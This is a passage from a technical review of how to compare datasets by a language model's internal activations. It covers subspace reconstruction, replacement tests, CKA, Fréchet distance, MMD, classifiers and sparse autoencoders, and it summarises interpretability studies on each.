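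*Representation biases* adds an extreme case from cryptography. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, so a system can in principle use information that has no recognisable pattern in its internal states. The method is usually too slow to be practical, and similar constraints may push neural networks towards simpler representations.

*Fresh in memory* gives an example of a low-variance signal in a language model. The researchers replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with made-up aliases and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on questions and answers about them in several stages, each covering different people. They then asked the model what each alias meant, in a question format absent from the fine-tuning data, and recorded its activations.

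With two stages, neither the first two principal components nor cosine similarity separated early from late aliases. At the last token, the average cosine similarity between an early and a late alias was 0.46, higher than the 0.41 between two late ones. Yet linear probes distinguished the two groups, even for aliases that were not in the probes' training data. In a version with six stages, probes distinguished the first stage from the last with over 90% accuracy.

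The average activations for the six stages lay almost on a straight line in training order. The plane that best fitted these averages contained only 1.13% of the variance of the individual activations. A reconstruction score would therefore hardly change if the reference subspace missed this plane entirely.

The researchers checked whether the probes were detecting something simpler, such as the length of the activations or the model's confidence. Matching the two groups on such statistics reduced the probes' accuracy at some token positions but did not remove the signal.

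The model can learn to use this information, but it is unclear whether it normally does, and the researchers do not claim that it does. After extra training to name the stage in which it had learned an alias, it did so with about 80% accuracy, including for aliases left out of that training.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models depend on directions outside the leading components. Wang used only a model's weights to work out which of its parts can pass information to one another, scoring how strongly the weights connect each pair. Wang then pooled the scores of all the attention heads to identify a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that differs from the one the leading principal components give. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, deleting this subspace destroyed 82% to 96% of the ability to copy whatever followed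 an earlier occurrence of the current token. A reference subspace could score highly on reconstruction and still leave out these two dimensions.

### Structure that comes from the data

Activations also contain patterns that come from the texts and that the model may never use. Suppose a model stores two quantities, x and y, as the two coordinates of an activation, and only x affects the model's output. In the first two datasets, y always equals x, while in a third, y always equals −x.

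With k = 1, the first dataset's component is the diagonal direction. It retains all of the second dataset's variance, for a score of 1, and none of the third's, for a score of 0. But the model ignores y, so it processes all three datasets the same way. The scores differ only because x and y are related differently in the texts.

This example is adapted from *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from Apollo Research, an AI safety lab. The post distinguishes "features of the activations", which help describe the statistical patterns in a layer, from "features of the model", which the model uses in its computations. It argues that methods such as PCA and sparse autoencoders are likely to find features of the activations when applied to one layer in isolation.

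Another of its examples is a layer of ten neurons that learns to turn a number x into x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. PCA can't identify this direction because it uses only the activations, and the output weights determine which direction matters. A reconstruction score would count variation in all ten directions equally.

Some commenters thought the post's title was overstated. One pointed out that the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each neuron, gives the right direction in this example. Others argued that a researcher can alter a feature and see whether the output changes. They also argued that a layer's activations are still a good place to start because they contain everything needed for the model's prediction.

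The authors replied that their argument was not meant to be conclusive, which is why the title has "may be" in it. But they noted that gradients and interventions both use information about what the model does next, and said that anyone who needs this information has conceded their main point. The two sides mostly agree about reconstruction scores. Activations from one place in the network can suggest that two datasets share processing, but testing this requires looking at later layers.

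Subspace reconstruction is less affected by one of the post's criticisms, that a sparse autoencoder may learn different features from the ones the model uses. For example, if a model represents red and blue squares and circles with separate features for "red" and "square", the autoencoder may learn a single feature for "red square". Reconstruction uses the subspace as a whole, so it doesn't depend on how the subspace is divided into features.

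In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) list as an open problem how to distinguish structure in the data from the model's computation. Besides the comparison with untrained networks described earlier, they recommend testing an interpretation on new kinds of data where the proposed mechanism should still work but simpler explanations should fail.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

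A replacement test measures whether the reference subspace contains what the later layers need:

1. Compute the mean μ and the components V from the reference dataset.
2. Run a text from the projected dataset through the model up to the chosen layer.
3. Replace each activation x with its reconstruction, μ + VVᵀ(x − μ).
4. Let the remaining layers run on the reconstructions.
5. Measure how much the model's loss or task accuracy changes.
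6. Repeat with random subspaces of the same size, and with μ alone.

Loss here is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. A useful summary is:

share of loss recovered = (loss with μ alone − loss with reconstructions) / (loss with μ alone − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and using μ alone raises it to 7.0. If the reference components give a loss of 3.4, they recover 90% of the loss, and if random directions give 6.8, they recover 5%. The projected dataset's own components are a more demanding comparison. If those recover 91%, the reference components do almost as well as components fitted to the dataset itself.

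The choice of μ affects the result of this test, as it affects the score. When Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on languages in XLM-R, much of the damage came from using the wrong language's mean.

The result also depends on which tokens' activations the researcher replaces. If the test replaces only the last token's activation in an early layer, later layers can still get the missing information from earlier tokens, as they did in Variengien and Winsor's experiments. The loss might then barely change even if the subspace leaves out something important.

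*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows how much the result can depend on what replaces the missing part. The researchers removed one direction from the residual stream at a time, by setting every activation's coordinate along it to a constant. For the first principal component, they also tried using the average coordinate for each token position. These are some of the resulting losses:

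| Model | Original | First component set to its overall mean | First component set to its mean at each position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |

Compared with a random direction, the first component seems very important in all four models. But in GPT-2 and Llama, using the average for each position restores almost all of the performance, even though these averages contain no information about the particular text. These two models need a suitable value there, probably because the first token's activation is so large, but the value doesn't have to depend on the text. In Qwen and Pythia-6.9B, the averages restore only part of the performance, a difference that the comparison with a random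 direction doesn't show.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran replacement tests on two-layer transformers. They trained the models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. The task was to predict the type of a closing bracket at least ten positions after its opening bracket.

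They simplified the second layer's keys and queries, the vectors that attention compares to determine which earlier tokens to use. They computed a singular value decomposition of keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, projected all keys and queries onto the leading directions, and ran the rest of the model. In effect, the training strings were the reference dataset and the test strings were the projected dataset.

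With only four directions, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original almost 100% of the time on strings whose patterns of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. On strings nested more deeply than any in training, a simplified model with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

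The leading directions seem to contain coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. This information is enough for familiar strings, but new ones require finer distinctions that account for less variance.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the code. When they kept 16 of that head's 64 dimensions, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. But they found no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting, possibly because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

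These experiments used small models and simplified the keys and queries rather than the residual stream. They still show that a subspace can pass a replacement test on one dataset and fail it on a closely related one. A researcher should therefore run the test on the projected dataset itself, and ideally also on harder examples of the same task.

### What the replacement test leaves open

Passing the test shows that the subspace is enough to preserve the model's performance on the texts used, but not that the model uses the subspace in the same way for both datasets. In the example with even and odd numbers, the reconstructions are identical to the original activations, so the loss does not change.

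Exchanging part of an activation between two prompts can help here. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) calls this subspace patching. If x is an activation from one prompt and y is an activation from another, at the same layer and token position, the model continues with:

new activation = x − VVᵀx + VVᵀy

The new activation has y's contents inside the subspace and x's contents outside it. Suppose x comes from "Is 7 odd?" and y from "Is 4 even?", where the correct answer to both is "Yes". If the subspace represents whether the number is even, patching should make the model treat 7 as even and answer "No". If it represents the answer, the model should still answer "Yes". Repeating this with many pairs would show what the two datasets share.

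A reconstructed or patched activation may also be unlike anything the model normally produces, so a rise in loss could come from the unusual activation rather than from the missing information.

A change in performance also doesn't show that the removed directions were specific to one property. Punglia and colleagues trained a classifier to identify a text's language from a model's activations, then removed a language subspace without retraining the classifier. Removing the subspace disrupted the classifier, but so did removing directions they had found without language labels. A language model's later layers are also fixed during a replacement test, so the replacement could disrupt them in the same way.

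Average loss and accuracy can also hide changes in behaviour. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removing the second principal component from Gemma-2-9B lowered the loss from 2.759 to 2.665, so the altered model predicted the text better than the original. Punglia and colleagues found that when their interventions improved accuracy on maths problems, the model had usually stopped answering in the requested language. Comparing the altered model's individual predictions with the original's, as Friedman and colleagues did, would reveal such changes.

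Finally, a researcher who uses PCA to choose which directions to test may never test the ones with little variance. *Representation biases* also warns that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the effects of others, so that the feature looks like the only cause of a behaviour when it is one of several. The paper recommends studying a system's behaviour in as many varied settings as possible and checking whether the features found so far account for all of that behaviour.

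## Which other measures answer what reconstruction leaves open?

Jorgensen also compared datasets by their singular values, which show how many directions a dataset varies in. Plotted from largest to smallest, they form the dataset's spectrum. The more steeply the spectrum falls, the fewer directions account for most of the variation. The effective rank summarizes the spectrum in one number.

### Arithmetic in GPT-2 small

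The thesis compares the spectra of seven datasets, all made of five-token strings:

- sums of two integers from 0 to 24, such as "3 + 7 =";
- the same strings with a multiplication sign;
- a mixture of these two;
- the sums with their characters in random order;
- strings laid out like sums, but with 24 randomly chosen tokens in place of the numbers;
- the first five tokens of sentences from the open copy of GPT-2's training data;
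- random tokens.

Addition and multiplication had the steepest spectra, while ordinary sentences and random tokens had the flattest. A regular layout doesn't fully explain the steep spectra, because the sums of random tokens have the same layout but a flatter spectrum. Jorgensen suggests that the model reuses similar activations for different sums of integers. However, the token vectors for small numbers may already be more alike than those for 24 random tokens, so the difference could exist before the first layer. Repeating the test on a model with trained token vectors and random weights elsewhere would help separate these explanations.

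The spectra for addition and multiplication were almost identical, but this doesn't mean the two datasets share directions. If one dataset has variances of 8, 4, 1 and 1 along axes 1 to 4, and another has the same variances along axes 5 to 8, their spectra are identical, but neither dataset's components retain any of the other's variance.

Jorgensen used t-SNE to distinguish the two datasets. This method plots each activation as a point in two dimensions and tries to keep close neighbours together. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, addition and multiplication formed separate clusters. Some of the shuffled sums lay among the ordinary sums in layers 1 and 4 but were separate from them by layer 7. Jorgensen suggests that early layers may not distinguish "2 + 2 =" from "+ 2 2 =".

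The separation is weak evidence of two different calculations. Each sum differs from the matching product by one token, which could be enough to separate them, and GPT-2 is bad at both tasks.

Another of Jorgensen's t-SNE experiments used a task that GPT-2 large could do. The prompts told the model to repeat a three-letter string and supplied the first two letters, so the model had to produce the third. At layer 8, the activations formed 26 clusters, one for each possible final letter of the prompt. By layer 24, they had regrouped by the letter the model was about to output, with smaller clusters for the prompt's final letter inside each group. A single reconstruction score for the whole dataset would not show this regrouping.

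A t-SNE plot is easy to overinterpret, because cluster sizes and the distances between clusters mean little, and the picture can change with the settings. A researcher can check an apparent separation in the original activation space by measuring what share of each activation's nearest neighbours come from its own dataset. If two equally large datasets are thoroughly mixed, the share should be about half.

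### CKA needs the same texts

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Gahtan and colleagues used to compare layers, tests whether two sets of activations arrange the same texts in the same way. Let X and Y be the two sets after centring, with one row per text in the same order. Linear CKA is:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The score is between 0 and 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either set leaves it unchanged. X and Y can have different numbers of columns, so they can come from different models.

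However, CKA requires the rows of the two sets to match. Suppose four texts have the one-dimensional activations 1, −1, 1 and −1 in both sets, so that CKA is 1. Reordering the second set as 1, 1, −1 and −1 lowers CKA to 0, even though the points are the same. There is no correct way to pair a set of sums with a sample of web pages, so CKA can't directly compare them.

When the texts match, CKA can detect similarities that reconstruction misses. In the earlier example, a model stored two quantities as (a, b, 0, 0) for one dataset and (0, 0, a, b) for another. The retained share was 0, but if both datasets contain the same pairs of quantities in the same order, CKA is 1. CKA is also 1 for the questions about even and odd numbers, so it doesn't detect that the answers have swapped, because reversing every activation doesn't change how the activations are arranged relative to one another.

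Studies of many tasks can avoid the matching problem by comparing models instead of datasets. *A Unified Framework for Decomposing Neural Representations and Analyzing Specialization* (Zhao, 2025) compares a generalist model trained on many tasks with specialist models trained on one task each. For each task, the generalist and the specialist can process the same inputs, and CKA measures how similar their activations are at each layer.

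Zhao found that, across more than 60 tasks, early layers encode general-purpose information, middle layers rapidly acquire task-specific information, and later layers refine it. This approach requires a specialist model for every task to compare with the generalist model. It also doesn't compare the tasks with one another, since the generalist could closely resemble two specialists while using unrelated directions for their tasks.

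### How reliable are similarity measures?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt tested whether such measures detect when activations lose useful information. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, starting with those with the least variance. They then measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. They counted the loss as detected once a measure gave a larger difference between the original and reduced activations than between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights.

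| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The original accuracy was 80%, and guessing would give 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each set, along which the activations are correlated. It was the most sensitive of the three but failed a different test. By this measure, layer 7 of one copy of BERT was more similar to every other layer of that copy than to layer 7 of another copy.

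CKA probably shares this weakness with the retained share, because both give more weight to directions with more variance.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark of 24 measures on 14 types of neural network. Some tests use groups of models in which each group was trained differently, for example with a different proportion of the correct labels replaced by random ones. A good measure should rate models within a group as more similar than models from different groups. In other tests, a good measure should give lower similarity to pairs of models whose predictions or accuracy differ more.

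No measure did well throughout. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs (networks of connected items). Its performance varied even within language. For BERT models trained to classify film reviews, CKA closely followed the distance between layers (rank correlation 0.96) but not differences in accuracy (correlation −0.06).

Rescaling also made a large difference. Two of the measures use the same Procrustes calculation, but one first rescales each set of activations to a fixed overall size. On the test with random labels, that measure scored 0.49 for these BERT models and the other scored 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

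The benchmark compares models on shared inputs, mostly at the last layer, so its rankings don't apply directly to subspace reconstruction. Researchers could build a similar test for datasets by replacing 10%, 20% and then 50% of a set of fantasy stories with sports reports and checking whether the score falls each time.

### Distances between whole distributions

The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of two datasets, using every direction in activation space. It doesn't require matched texts:

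squared distance = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + trace(C_A + C_B − 2√(√C_A C_B √C_A))

The square roots here are matrix square roots. If both datasets have principal components along the same axes, the second term simplifies to the sum, over those axes, of the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Researchers often use this distance to judge image generators, by comparing a network's activations on generated and real images. The covariance comparison that Chang and colleagues used for languages is related but leaves out the means.

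In the earlier example with maths problems and harmful prompts, the covariances were equal and the means differed by 2 along the fourth axis. The squared Fréchet distance is therefore 4, although the subspace overlap was at least 0.96. It would also be 4 if the means differed by 2 along the second axis, where the standard deviation is 2 and the two clouds would overlap heavily. The distance measures how far apart the datasets are but not how easily they can be separated.

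Fréchet distance also misses differences in the shape of distributions. If half of a dataset's activations are −1 and half are 1, their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so their Fréchet distance from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance is 0. Small samples cause the opposite problem. Two samples from the same source will have slightly different means and covariances, so the distance between them will be above 0.

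Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences in shape. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are, and compares similarities within and between datasets:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 for nearby activations and close to 0 for distant ones. With this kernel, the true MMD is 0 only if the two distributions are identical. The researcher must choose how quickly similarity falls with distance, and a poor choice can make every pair of activations look alike or unrelated. High-variance directions dominate the distances, so detecting a difference along a low-variance direction may take many texts. Shuffling the dataset labels gives a significance test for both MMD and the Fréchet distance.

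### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

A classifier can find a direction that separates two datasets even if that direction accounts for little of the variance. The researcher trains it on activations from both datasets, labelled by source, and tests it on held-out texts. If the test set is balanced and the datasets don't differ, the accuracy should be about 50%. With 200 test texts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 60% is good evidence of a difference.

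In the example with harmful prompts, a classifier that uses the fourth coordinate is almost always right. If the means differed by the same amount along the second axis, the best classifier would be right only 69% of the time. The Fréchet distance is the same in both cases. A linear classifier can fail if two datasets have the same mean and differ only in spread, so a nonlinear one is worth trying too.

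The main weakness of using a classifier to compare datasets is that almost any two collections of text differ in some way, if only in punctuation or source. High accuracy also doesn't mean the difference is large, because the classifier can rely on a signal that accounts for very little of the variance, as in *Fresh in memory*.

A classifier also needs examples from both datasets, while reconstruction needs only the reference dataset to score a new text. This makes reconstruction useful for out-of-distribution detection, which *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines as deciding whether a single input comes from the same distribution as the training data. A large reconstruction error would suggest that the input comes from a different distribution.

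### Sparse autoencoders trained on one dataset and tested on another

The method most similar to subspace reconstruction is to train a sparse autoencoder on the reference dataset and measure how well it reconstructs activations from the projected dataset. PCA reconstructs every activation from the same k directions, whereas a sparse autoencoder has thousands of directions and uses only a few, selected for each activation. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, autoencoders that used 64 directions per activation reconstructed more of the variance outside the first principal component than 64 principal components did, but they still missed 12% to 33% of it.

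In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison in both directions on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They used activations from the middle of the network to train one autoencoder on chatbot conversations and another on the Pile, a large collection of general text. The last column shows how much the model's loss rose when the reconstructions replaced its activations.

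| Trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Active features per token | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 81.2% | 57 | 0.39 |
| Pile | Chat | 75.4% | 75 | 0.50 |
| Pile | Pile | 80.8% | 63 | 0.28 |
| Chat | Pile | 74.2% | 71 | 0.62 |

Each autoencoder explained 92% to 93% as much variance on the other dataset as the autoencoder trained on that dataset, so the loss in variance explained was almost symmetrical. But using the wrong autoencoder increased the damage to the model's predictions by 29% for chat and more than doubled it for the Pile. The wrong autoencoder also used more features on both datasets, so limiting both autoencoders to the same number would probably widen the gaps in variance explained. The study trained only one autoencoder on each dataset. It also wrapped the Pile texts in the same chat format, which may have made the datasets more alike.

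The gap can be much larger for specialised text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested an autoencoder that they had trained on educational web pages with Qwen-2.5-7B, and a publicly available one for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Test text | Variance explained, Qwen | Variance explained, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| General web text | 71.9% | 67.2% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 66.8% |
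| Chemistry | 57.1% | 55.1% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 65.7% |

Russian seems very different from general text in Qwen but hardly different in Llama. The models, the autoencoders and their training could all contribute to this, so we can't treat the score as a fixed distance between two kinds of text.

Koriagin and colleagues then trained a second, smaller autoencoder for each specialised domain on what the first did not reconstruct. Adding its output to the first one's raised the variance explained for Russian in Qwen from 45.5% to 72.5% and changed the result for general text by less than 1%. With PCA, a researcher can similarly compute the principal components of the part of the projected dataset that lies outside the reference subspace, then read the texts that lie furthest along them to see what the reference dataset lacked.

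The training text also affects how well an autoencoder transfers. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) had models generate text from only a start marker, then trained autoencoders on that text. Across five test datasets, these autoencoders performed more consistently than those trained on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, though autoencoders trained on the Pile did about as well. A model's own output might therefore also serve as a broad reference dataset for PCA.

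### Naming the differences

Sparse features can describe how two datasets differ, which a reconstruction score cannot do. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features each text activated. They ranked the features by how much more often they appeared in one dataset than in the other. In tests on film descriptions from different genres and answers in different tones, the top features matched the known differences fairly well. A language model scored the matches, giving averages of 0.75 out of 1 for genre and 0.8 for tone.

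They also applied the method to chatbot answers and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models did. Because they ran the answers through Llama, this result describes the texts and not Grok-4's internal processing. Studying how a particular model processes text would require an autoencoder trained on that model's own activations.

The method was two to eight times cheaper than asking a language model to find the differences, and it found larger differences. But *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested a slightly modified version and found that simple methods based on language models are competitive with it.

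Many individual features also change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, two runs of a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites later work in which the subspaces spanned by the features were largely the same across runs. This favours using subspaces to measure similarity, even if features are easier to describe.

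A feature that works on one dataset may also fail on another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. The features transferred inconsistently to new kinds of question, and linear classifiers trained on the residual stream outperformed them within each kind.

### Data that form several clusters

Comparing datasets with a single subspace can miss differences within clusters. Suppose two datasets each have half of their activations around (10, 0, 0) and half around (−10, 0, 0). Within each cluster, the reference dataset varies only along axis 2 and the projected dataset only along axis 3, both with a variance of 1. With k = 1, the reference component runs along axis 1, between the clusters, and retains 100/101 of the projected dataset's variance. If each cluster is centred and compared separately, the retained share is 0.

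Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit a model that divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and ten-dimensional subspace. It represents an activation x in region j as:

x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + noise

Here μⱼ is the region's centre, the columns of Wⱼ span its subspace, and z is the activation's position within that subspace. The researchers trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as films, while others covered a single word in different contexts.

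Shafran and colleagues designed the method to find and control concepts, but it could also compare datasets. A researcher could fit the regions on a broad sample of text, count how many activations from each dataset fall in each region, and compute retained shares within the regions that both datasets use. The result would depend on the number of regions, because using more regions made each one narrower. A concept such as emotion often covered several neighbouring regions, so activations from two datasets on the same subject could fall in different regions. Small datasets would leave too few activations in most regions for a reliable comparison.

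### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many directions does a dataset vary in? | Singular value spectrum | Identical spectra can come from unrelated directions |
| Which texts have similar activations? | t-SNE plot | Cluster sizes and distances between clusters mean little |
| Do two models or layers arrange the same texts alike? | CKA | Needs matched texts and can miss the loss of weak directions |
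| How far apart are two datasets overall? | Fréchet distance or MMD | The first ignores shape; the second depends on the kernel |
| Does anything distinguish the datasets? | Classifier tested on new texts | May rely on trivial differences |
| Which concepts are more common in one dataset? | Sparse autoencoder | Features change between training runs |
| Do the datasets vary alike within each cluster? | Local subspaces | Needs many activations and a choice of regions |
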